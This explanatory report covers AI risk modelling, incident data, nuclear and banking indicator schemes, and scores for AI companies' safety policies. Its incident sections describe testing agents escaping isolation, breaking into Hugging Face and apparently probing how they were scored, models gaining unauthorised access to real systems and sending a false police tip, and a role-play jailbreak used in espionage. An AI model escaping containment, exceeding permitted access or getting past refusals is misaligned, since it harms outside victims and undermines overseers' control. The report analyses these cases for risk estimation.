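When criminals use AI, some of their attacks would have succeeded without it. If AI makes an attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, two out of every three successful AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway. Counting all three as harm caused by AI would triple the true figure.

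#### How much damage?

Incident reports rarely measure damage in the units that a risk model uses. According to SC Media, the first wave of the malware compromised more than 170 software packages, which together had over 518 million downloads. An analyst who assumed $1 of damage per download would get $518 million, while one who assumed $100,000 of repairs per package would get $17 million. Both assumptions are invented, but the model's expected damage would differ by the same factor of 30. Databases should record the number of affected systems, the repair costs and the lost business separately, so that modellers can apply the same definition of damage to every incident.

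### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers first tricked Claude through extended role-play, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. Anthropic's November 2025 report described about 30 targets and a small number of successful break-ins.

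The case for a change is strongest for parameter A, the number of attempts per attacker. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper limit because it assumes that staff time is the only constraint and that each task takes the same effort. Access to computers, the choice of targets and the fear of discovery could make the real increase much smaller.

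The campaign provides less evidence about P, the chance of success. "A small number" out of 30 might mean two (7%) or four (13%). Even an exact figure would not measure uplift, because nobody knows how often the same group succeeds without AI.

The number of state-backed groups, N, should hardly change, since such groups existed before they used AI. The control indicator for deployment should change, because the attackers used role-play to get past the model's refusals in a real attack. Anthropic later detected the campaign, which is evidence that its monitoring can work, but one detection does not show what share of such campaigns it catches.

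### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. SC Media reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and gained access to private files and credentials. METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored.

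In a model of criminal misuse, no change to a parameter can account for this event. No criminal group took part, so N was zero, and any number of attempts multiplied by zero gives no harm. The breach instead reveals a missing pathway, from a developer's own test to an outside victim. A simple model of that pathway would be

harmful runs per year = test runs × P(system can get out) × P(it attacks an outside target, given that it can)

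Modellers would then multiply the result by the average damage per harmful run. One of the three factors depends on how much a developer tests, another on how well it contains the tests and the third on how its models behave.

Analysts can tell the two kinds of incident apart by checking whether the existing model could account for the event with different numbers. If it could, they should update the numbers, as with a tenth ransomware attack in a year when the model predicted five. If it couldn't, they need to add a pathway, as with the Hugging Face breach.

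The breach is also evidence against the assumption that runs are independent. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and a group of 700 would be practically impossible. The model should therefore include a common cause, such as a message board through which one agent can influence the rest. For the same reason, analysts should count the breach as a single incident involving 700 agents.

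When an incident reveals a new pathway, analysts have no established frequency for it. They added the pathway because the incident happened, so an estimate based on that incident alone would probably be too high. They need to search older records for similar events and for runs without one, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

### What happened when Anthropic searched its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The six runs formed three incidents, because four affected the same company. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact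 had not noticed the unauthorised access.

The first search found only three of the four incidents known by September. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it missed a batch of transcripts that included a break-in from January 2026. For the wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

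The rate depends almost entirely on the choice of denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. To estimate the chance that Claude attacks a real target when it can reach one, analysts instead need the number of runs in which the connection was open by mistake and Claude had been told to attack something. That number may be much smaller than either denominator, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner.

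Even a correct historical rate may no longer apply after a new control is added. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. If the filter works, analysts should give runs from before it was added less weight when they estimate the chance of a future escape.

The incidents are also poor evidence about ordinary use, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The company believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. The incidents should therefore change the estimates for tests before release, but should affect the estimates for released products only to the extent that they show how the models behave.

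### AISI's 122 runs

AISI reported that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in a routine test, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Unlike most such counts, this one includes the total number of runs, so analysts can estimate a rate directly. If they start with no opinion about the rate, the estimate is that about 9% of runs include an unsanctioned action, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 14%.

The number of affected runs is a better basis for the estimate than the number of actions. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across runs, they would have affected about 18 runs instead of 10. The clustering suggests that some runs were especially prone to unsanctioned actions, or that one such action made others more likely. A risk model could represent this with an 8% chance that a run is affected and an average of 1.9 unsanctioned actions per affected run.

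These figures should change the estimated chance that an AI system begins a harmful sequence during this kind of test. They provide little evidence of how often the sequence ends in serious damage, or how often agents misbehave in an office. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs, but the two counts differ in most respects. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions more broadly. Anthropic's total also includes many runs in which Claude may never have had a reason to look outside the test.

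### Grading near misses

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. But near misses differ greatly in severity, and a plain count would weight them all equally.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic considers much less severe than the break-ins, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. In one case, a model that was supposed to complete a practice form found the real one on a US State Department website. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* describes another case, in which a model sent police a false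 tip about a homicide.

Modellers could grade each near miss by the chance that a similar event would end in serious harm, as nuclear regulators already do. The examples below are real, but their grades and probabilities are invented.

| Grade | What the AI system did | Example | Chance that a similar event ends in serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used a gap in its test environment but compromised nothing outside | Configuration errors that Anthropic's models used | 1 in 100,000 |
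| 2 | Acted on an outside system without breaking in | The visa applications | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | Broke into an outside system and went no further | An Anthropic research model that stopped its attack | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Took production data or spread to other systems | A malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 that ran on 15 real systems | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a developer records 200 events of grade 1, 50 of grade 2, 10 of grade 3 and 4 of grade 4 in a year. The expected number of serious harms is

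200/100,000 + 50/10,000 + 10/1,000 + 4/100 = 0.057

Grade 4 accounts for only 4 of the 264 events but 70% of the estimated risk. If a better detector found another 200 events of grade 1, the plain count would rise by 76% but the estimated risk by only 4%. Using the estimate instead of the count would therefore give developers less reason to fear that better detection will make them appear more dangerous.

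A good grade also reflects why the event stopped. The package registry's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and they would probably catch some similar packages in future. The visa applications failed because they were incomplete, which is closer to luck, and modellers should give luck less credit than a reliable safeguard.

Some near misses provide evidence about whether an AI system will stop itself. In five of Anthropic's six runs, the model recognised that its target was real. The research model then stopped in its one run, while Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. In the sixth run, Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then dismissed the suspicion. One stop in five is weak evidence about how often models stop, because four of the five runs used the same model in the same test. Anthropic also warns that these were not controlled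 comparisons.

### Applying old incidents to new products

A new product has no incident record, so its developers have to judge which past failures could happen to it. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool for this, built with data on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. The language model GPT-4o labels each product and incident with eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The tool then scores each incident by how many features it shares with the product, weighting some more than others, and by how similar their descriptions are. It shows the five highest-scoring incidents, along with possible scenarios and safeguards.

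For an email marketing product, RiskLens suggested an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method, which compared only the texts, suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user. In 246 such comparisons, a judge preferred the RiskLens suggestion 86% of the time. The figure was 85% for products from the following 20 months, even though autonomous agents' share of the products had risen from 1% to 18%.

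GPT-4o judged the comparisons, but it had also labelled the features and supplied the relevance ratings used to train the tool. The results may therefore mainly show that RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's relevance judgements. One of the researchers rated 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which is some reassurance but not an independent check. Twenty-one users also rated the risk plans they wrote with the tool as better than their first attempts, but there was no control group, and people often improve a plan when they return to it.

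Tang and colleagues used those users' comments to add 13 features, including existing safeguards and how a failure happened. These features can help distinguish products that look alike but differ in the one safeguard that would have prevented the incident. The new version won 91% of its comparisons, up from 86%, but the criteria had also changed, so the gain may not be a real improvement.

None of this shows that incidents recur in the products for which RiskLens suggests them. A relevance score is not a probability, so analysts should not use it to weight old incidents in a frequency estimate. The tool is better suited to finding pathways that a risk model has left out. Its developers point out that even rejecting a suggestion can be useful, if the reason is a safeguard that the earlier product lacked.

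### Learning from insurance losses

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk correctly and a standard way to combine old expectations with new claims. They give the observed rate a weight Z, called its credibility:

new estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

If the prior counts as much as β years of data and the insurer has observed t years, then Z = t / (β + t). This gives the same result as the gamma-Poisson rule for incident counts, with policy-years as the measure of exposure. Suppose an insurer expects 2 claims per 100 policy-years and gives that expectation the weight of 200 policy-years. It then sees 12 claims in 300 policy-years, or 4 per 100. Z is 0.6, so the new estimate is 3.2 claims per 100 policy-years.

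The calculation assumes that claims are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could affect many policyholders at once. If nine of the 12 claims came from a single failure at a supplier, only the other three would be independent, and the estimate for independent claims would fall to 1.4%. The insurer would have to model the shared failure separately, as a rare event that produces many claims. Averaging the two kinds of claim together would overstate the everyday risk and hide the chance of a very large loss.

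Loss data also age quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so insurance claims from a year ago involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's. They therefore expect conventional insurance models to lag behind, and suggest using performance tests to set prices in place of the missing loss data.

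Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool incidents in a shared database, require a technical investigation before paying major claims, and work with AI developers to track how much policyholders use AI. An earlier project that pooled closed malpractice claims led to better medical practices and, they say, helped sharply reduce deaths. An appendix to their report compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use, as a first attempt to supply the missing data on exposure. If insurers also recorded each policyholder's test results, they could eventually measure how losses change with test scores, which modellers currently have to ask experts to estimate.

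## Indicator schemes in nuclear power, banking and AI companies

Nuclear regulators and banks have long tied indicators to decisions, and AI companies are now trying to do the same. The most instructive scheme comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which used risk models to set some of its thresholds.

### Coloured thresholds for nuclear plants

Operators of US nuclear plants send performance indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every quarter, and the NRC rates each one by colour. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators, on topics such as unplanned shutdowns, backup power and emergency drills, but the security indicators are secret.

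The shutdown indicator is a rate, so it allows for exposure:

value = unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Three shutdowns in 8,000 hours give a value of 2.6, which is green, but three in 6,500 hours give 3.2, which is white. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose the limits.

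| Colour | Shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Basis for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | About 95% of plants had stayed within it |
| White | Over 3, up to 6 | Yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Over 6, up to 25 | Yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Over 25 | – |

The green limit is based on what plants normally achieve. To set the other two, analysts raised the shutdown rate in computer risk models of a sample of plants until the chance of core damage had grown by the chosen amount. Campos and colleagues' fictional rule for Cybench had no such calculation to connect a 60% score to a 1% chance of $500 million in damage.

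The NRC could not tie every indicator to risk data. Unplanned changes in a reactor's power have no yellow or red limit for this reason, even though the agency regards them as an early sign of more serious trouble. The limits for coolant leaks come from plants' operating rules.

Staff set the limit for emergency drills with a rough calculation. They estimated from inspection reports that emergency teams had performed 96% of 1,410 key actions correctly, subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points and rounded the result up to 90%. They conceded that the method might not be rigorous. A plant has about 120 such actions in the two years that the indicator covers, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points. A plant whose failure rate had risen from 4% to 8% would still be rated green more than 80% of the time.

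The NRC wanted indicators that it could measure objectively and verify, that sampled performance fairly, and that allowed a risk-based threshold. They also had to leave time to fix problems and encourage the right behaviour. The last requirement proved difficult. Some in the industry warned that counting manual shutdowns against operators might make them hesitate to shut down a reactor. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some shutdowns, and kept the original.

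A plant could also do well on the drill indicator by coaching one team and sending it to every exercise. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, the share of emergency staff who take part in drills. An AI developer could similarly do well on a known safety test by preparing a model for it, and a second indicator could count the kinds of attack the developer tested.

### Fixed responses and the work of inspectors

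The colours determine which of five levels of response the NRC applies, from "Licensee Response", where the operator fixes its own problems, to "Unacceptable Performance". As performance declines, the agency adds meetings and inspections, and it can eventually issue orders or suspend the operating licence. It adopted this system partly to make its actions more predictable.

According to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025), 85 of 94 reactors were in the best category of this scale for 2024 and the other nine were in the second. An indicator that is nearly always green can still show when a plant gets much worse, but it does little to distinguish the other plants from one another.

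Inspectors check the operators' figures, examine areas the indicators don't cover, and review how well each operator finds and fixes its own problems. Their findings are also colour-coded, and a bad finding can trigger a response even if every indicator is green.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that a vote in March 2026 and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The agency cites better performance across the industry since 2000. But if the indicators are good only because inspections kept standards high, they may worsen with fewer inspections, and the cut also makes any decline harder to notice.

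### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic coolant had leaked through a crack and eaten away the steel until only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The damage had developed over years, but the plant's performance indicators were green.

The coolant-leak indicator gave the plant the correct colour, because the leak was small compared with the legal limit on which the indicator's threshold was based. But that limit was set for the amount of water lost, and the danger came from where the water was going. No indicator counted the other signs, such as air filters that clogged with rust and acid deposits much more often than usual.

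When the NRC designed the scheme, it compared its indicators with the records of 17 reactors that its senior managers had rated. Davis-Besse was one of four in the "average" group. The indicators could generally separate poor plants from superior ones but were less effective for average ones. The groups reflected the managers' opinions, so agreement with them could not reveal a problem that the managers had missed. SaferAI's check of simulated experts against human experts has the same weakness. The NRC also tested the indicators against events instead of opinions, by checking whether they had worsened before events that raised the chance of core damage.

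A green indicator can be weak evidence that a plant is good. The NRC and the industry made a similar comparison for releases of radioactive material, using 11 plants that they considered poor and six that they considered good. Four of the poor plants and none of the good ones had a white indicator, so a white result was strong evidence of a problem. But the other seven poor plants were green. If one plant in five is poor, a green result lowers the chance that a given plant is poor only from 20% to 14%.

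Davis-Besse shows that a plant can have good indicators and serious hidden damage at the same time, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. The NRC expects a limited number of serious events to occur with little or no warning.

### Calculating how close an event came to disaster

The NRC learns from such events through a programme that it set up in 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If something happens at a plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given the equipment that was working at the time. If a piece of equipment was broken, they calculate how much its absence raised the chance of core damage while it was out of service:

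increase = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × days with the fault / 365

The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. Its 2024 list includes a 195-day leak in an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant. If the leak raised the yearly chance of core damage from 10 to 25 in a million (invented rates), the increase over those 195 days would be 15 × 195/365, or about 8 in a million.

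NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) gives an increase in core damage probability of 3 in a million for the South Texas Project, where a relief valve failed to open from the control room in October 2024. For Davis-Besse, NRC analysts put the increase at about 6 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times higher. Each event would add one to a simple count of precursors.

This method is a more rigorous version of grading near misses. The earlier example graded AI incidents using invented probabilities, while NRC analysts take theirs from a risk model of the particular plant. The analysts can also include known faults that caused no visible event. For AI, analysts could estimate how much a disabled filter raised the chance of serious misuse while it was off. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters would be a natural case, but the calculation would need a risk model with a term for those filters.

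It would also have to be faster. The South Texas analysis was complete almost eight months after the valve failed, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026. Reactors change slowly enough for old results to remain useful, but if the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it would roughly quadruple before such an analysis was ready.

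### Indicators in banks

Banks use KRIs and KCIs for operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, human error, faulty computer systems or outside events such as fraud. Risk managers usually start with a type of loss, work out what tends to come before it and look for something the bank already records. For payments sent to the wrong account, a KRI might be the number of payments staff enter by hand. The matching KCI might be the share of these payments that a second employee checks.

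Each indicator typically has an amber and a red limit, and an owner who must explain any breach. Managers review the limits periodically and after a large loss or a change in the business. For example, if staff stop entering payments by hand, the old KRI will fall to zero even if the new software has errors.

To find out whether an indicator predicts losses, a bank has to compare it with later losses and also count its false alarms. Suppose a serious loss follows 4% of months, and the indicator is red in 60% of the months before a loss and 10% of the others. The chance of a loss after a red month is

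0.04 × 0.60 / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 20%

The warning is useful because it raises the chance of a serious loss fivefold, but four out of five red months are still false alarms. The bank would also struggle to establish the 60%, because four years of monthly records would contain only about two serious losses, and an indicator could catch both by luck. Banks and AI developers can both test indicators of small, frequent errors much better than indicators of rare disasters.

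The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, used to let some banks calculate how much capital they needed for operational risk with internal models that took account of their business conditions and controls. In 2017 the committee replaced this option with a standard formula, because the models were complex and their results varied too much between banks to compare. This suggests that a regulator who lets each AI company build its own risk model may be unable to tell whether a low estimate reflects a safer company or a more lenient model. It does not show that the banks' indicators failed to predict losses.

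### How AI companies score

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something.

The KRI score depends mainly on whether the company defines thresholds for its risk indicators in words (45%) and in numbers (45%). The remaining 10% depends on whether it monitors outside changes, such as attackers' abilities. The KCI score covers thresholds for containment (35%), deployment (35%) and assurance (30%). The table also shows KRI scores calculated from the published component scores using these weights.

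| Company | KRI score, as published | KRI score, recalculated | KCI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 34% | 32% |
| G42 | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| Meta | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 24% | 21% | 38% |
| Microsoft | 22% | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Magic | 21% | 23% | 13% |
| Naver | 15% | 5% | 4% |
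| Cohere | 15% | 6% | 6% |

For ten companies, the published KRI score does not match its components. NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere each score 15%, which cannot be a weighted average because none of their component scores exceeds 10%. The KCI scores do match their components. Recalculating the KRI scores from their components hardly changes the overall results, since no company exceeds 34% either way, but Meta no longer ties for first place on KRIs.

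Google DeepMind scores highest on KCIs because it uses a published scale of security levels for containment. OpenAI scores only 5% on containment but has the highest scores for deployment and assurance. No company scores above 10% for numerical deployment thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every KCI criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve by adopting commitments that others have already made.

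The main objection is that SaferAI wrote both the standard and the assessment. The criteria come from Campos and colagues' framework, and three people worked on both papers. A company that manages risk well in another way could still get a low score. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons and quotations for every score, so others can check the scoring.

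Other assessors rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which considers other safety work as well as written commitments, gives them 5% and 20%. The exact percentages depend on SaferAI's criteria and weights, but anyone can read the policies and verify that none sets a numerical limit for jailbreaks.

The scores also measure what companies promise, not how good the promises are or whether the companies keep them. A company could score well for thresholds that are too high to detect a dangerous model.

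### Thresholds that moved

Unlike the NRC's shutdown limits, few AI thresholds are numbers that an outsider can check. OpenAI's policy has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it defines as achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, but people could still disagree about what counts as a generation.

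Google DeepMind's policy became less measurable between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" without giving a figure. A draft of xAI's policy included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking scores exceeded the draft's thresholds.

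Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. OpenAI's policy has a comparable clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its policy. This reasoning is sound for the risk that one company adds, but if every company applies it, safeguards can weaken across the industry without any new evidence that the models are safer.

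Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its scores apply to the old version. The new version no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes xAI and Google DeepMind made. Published reasons let outsiders judge whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or merely relaxed its rules.

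After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tightened security for its work on GPT-6 Astra. It also promised to limit how much harder its models may become to monitor, but has not yet given a number. Tightening controls is different from revising the risk model, which did not predict the breach.

### What obliges a company to revise its risk model

Several companies have rules about when to retest their models. Microsoft promises to retest at least every six months, and Naver every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. A new test score helps only if someone uses it to revise the estimate of harm, and the policies are much weaker on that step. No company scores above 10% for using the results of open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour to update its risk models.

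Google DeepMind's version 2.0 came close to such a rule. It said that the company's safety case for a model "will be updated" through new attack tests and revised threat models, and it listed attempted misuse among the evidence to monitor after release. Under version 3.0, the company may update the case if it considers this necessary. For models with its third level of safeguards, Anthropic's older policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk. This is more useful than a general promise to review, because it is harder for a company to explain away a bad result it has already described.

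Jackson and colleagues explain that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced AI models. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify. A company could therefore submit either a Bayesian network or a short written scenario and claim to comply.

California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make them vague, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a 1% limit on jailbreaks than that it failed to act "as appropriate". A regulator could remove the incentive to be vague by specifying which numbers a policy must contain.

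### Triggers and a register of assumptions

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted new evidence, as well as scheduled dates, to trigger revisions of a risk model. This was because a fixed schedule can leave the model out of date when AI improves quickly, and it wastes effort when little has changed.

A deadline is still useful as a backstop, because a review prompted by evidence happens only if someone notices the evidence and admits that it matters. Without a deadline, a company may not look very hard for reasons to review its model.

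The list of assumptions that the participants proposed could look like the register below. The entries are invented, but the events in the last column are real.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Confidence | What would trigger a revision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more dangerous model gets a higher Cybench score | Scores rose steadily from 2024 | Medium | Two models tie at the top but differ on a harder test | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%, but only Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack |
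| Every attack begins with a human attacker | Records of past cybercrime | High | An AI system attacks an outside target that nobody chose | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Novices need a skilled partner to complete a hacking task | Few finished the harder tasks in RAND's trial | Medium | An AI agent completes the tasks with little help | Claude Code did so for less than $20 |

The "High" in the second row shows a weakness of the register. Modellers can list only the assumptions they know they are making, and the ones they are most confident about may seem too obvious to write down. Outside reviewers could help by asking what else would have to be true for the estimate to hold.

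Someone also has to watch for the triggers. Jackson and colleagues suggest using threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI, but only the developer has routine access to the logs.

### Who should maintain the models

Some participants thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should check, challenge or extend them with independent information. Developers know their own systems best and can pay for the work, but they benefit commercially from low risk estimates. An outside body would be more credible but might lack the information to produce better estimates.

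The participants disagreed less about audits. An organisation should not help a developer with its risk model and later audit the same model. By that standard, SaferAI should not be the only assessor of the G42 policy it helped write.

Participants looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of independent research groups, as an example for a body that brings many risk models together. But they noted that governments have put pressure on the panel and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies and governments could have similar reasons to prefer low estimates of risk. A smaller, more specialised body might work faster but find it harder to win trust and obtain data.

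The participants favoured sharing different amounts of detail with different groups. The public might see a risk model's structure and main conclusions, while trusted technical bodies might see the specific attack paths and numbers. The participants also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, and a neutral organisation to collect reports. Their example was NASA's aviation reporting system, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with their regulator.

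Under the NRC's scheme, operators supply the data, while the agency checks the figures, sets the thresholds and runs its own risk models of the plants. To do the same, an AI regulator would need staff who can build such models and a legal right to the developers' records. The workshop's participants worried that risk modelling and AI testing both have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

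## Checking laboratory predictions against real outcomes

Insurers can test a flood model against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models cannot be tested this way, because the catastrophes they cover have not happened and the records of near misses are poor. Showing that a model is accurate requires comparing it with outcomes, but people build these models to avoid those outcomes. Modellers have therefore looked for partial checks, while critics doubt that laboratory results can predict real harm with much accuracy.

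### Why outcomes are hard to use

Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% under the first model and 99.9% under the second, so it hardly favours either. Analysts who initially considered the two models equally likely to be right would still give the first a 48% chance after ten years without a catastrophe. The evidence would favour the second model by 20 to 1 only after about 330 such years, and AI systems, attackers and defences would change many times before then.

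Ordinary cybercrime happens often enough to measure, but other changes can hide the effect of AI. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the same observation.

| Explanation | Attempted attacks | Share that succeed | Share of successes that victims report | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| AI helps attackers, but defences improve | Up by half | Down by a third | No change | No change |
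| AI helps attackers, but victims report less | Doubled | No change | Halved | No change |

Records of individual attack steps could help distinguish between these explanations. Murray and colleagues suggest that threat-intelligence firms, or companies that face many attacks, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, could notice a change in the number of attempts or in the success rate of one step. These companies can also count some failed attacks, which incident databases mostly miss. But AI capabilities and crime statistics both keep changing, so even these companies would struggle to link a change to one level of capability. Murray and colleagues advise anyone attempting to make that link to record both the best closed model and the best freely downloadable model at each date, because attackers can use them in different ways.

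Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their nine cyber models, reasoning that attackers probably adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up, losses could stay flat even though the models describe attackers correctly. Modellers could then blame any failed prediction on better defences, unless they had recorded beforehand how much they expected defences to improve.

### What the critics object to

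*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it occurs and estimating its consequences. A benchmark covers the first task and part of the second, but it does not show whether criminals will adopt a capability. Adoption depends on whether the capability saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection.

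Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. AI can write convincing emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. If the loss of free domains cut phishing so sharply, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what held criminals back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that an obvious scam helps its senders find the most gullible victims, so scammers may not even want better emails.

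This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect but weaker evidence against a slow one because, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, criminals may take years to adopt AI. The choice of dates also matters, since industry counts of phishing rose fourfold between 2020 and 2025. A steady number of reports does not rule out larger losses per victim.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's other historical example is a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool image-recognition software. The landmark paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case in which criminals used the technique to cause harm in a working system, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead.

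Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked AI assistants 100 technical questions that an attacker might realistically ask. The assistants usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and the researchers rated the risk as moderate. Their rating applies to the chat assistants of early 2025 and does not cover the agents that have since completed whole simulated attacks.

Khlaaf and West (2025) begin with military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In safety engineering, validation means confirming that a system does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and there is no general test for vehicles. Khlaaf and West argue that general puzzles similarly cannot show how a language model will perform in intelligence work or weapons targeting. They call capability evaluations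 a "weak substitute" for established testing.

Yet Khlaaf and West want more numbers. They criticise AI companies for promising that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. By contrast, a device at the highest level of a standard safety scale may fail at most 0.01% of the times it is needed. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Like Campos and colleagues, Khlaaf and West also insist that elected bodies, not technologists, should decide how much risk is tolerable.

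Their argument is most convincing for systems that armed forces rely on, where the danger is that the AI fails at its task. It applies less well to criminal uses, which are dangerous when the AI works. They also treated worries about AI systems acting autonomously as speculative, a judgement that is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

### The modellers' reply

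Modellers accept much of this criticism. Murray and colleagues cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda in arguing that capability scores leave out attackers and victims, and they build risk models for that reason. Swanda later co-authored the cyber report, and Lukošiūtė advised on the methods paper.

Jackson and colleagues defend explicit numbers on the grounds that events can prove them wrong. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase damage, almost any outcome fits, but a predicted tenfold increase can plainly fail to appear. They add that a risk model does not have to predict the future perfectly. Governments and companies have to make decisions about new AI systems now, and a flawed estimate with visible assumptions may help them more than an unstated guess.

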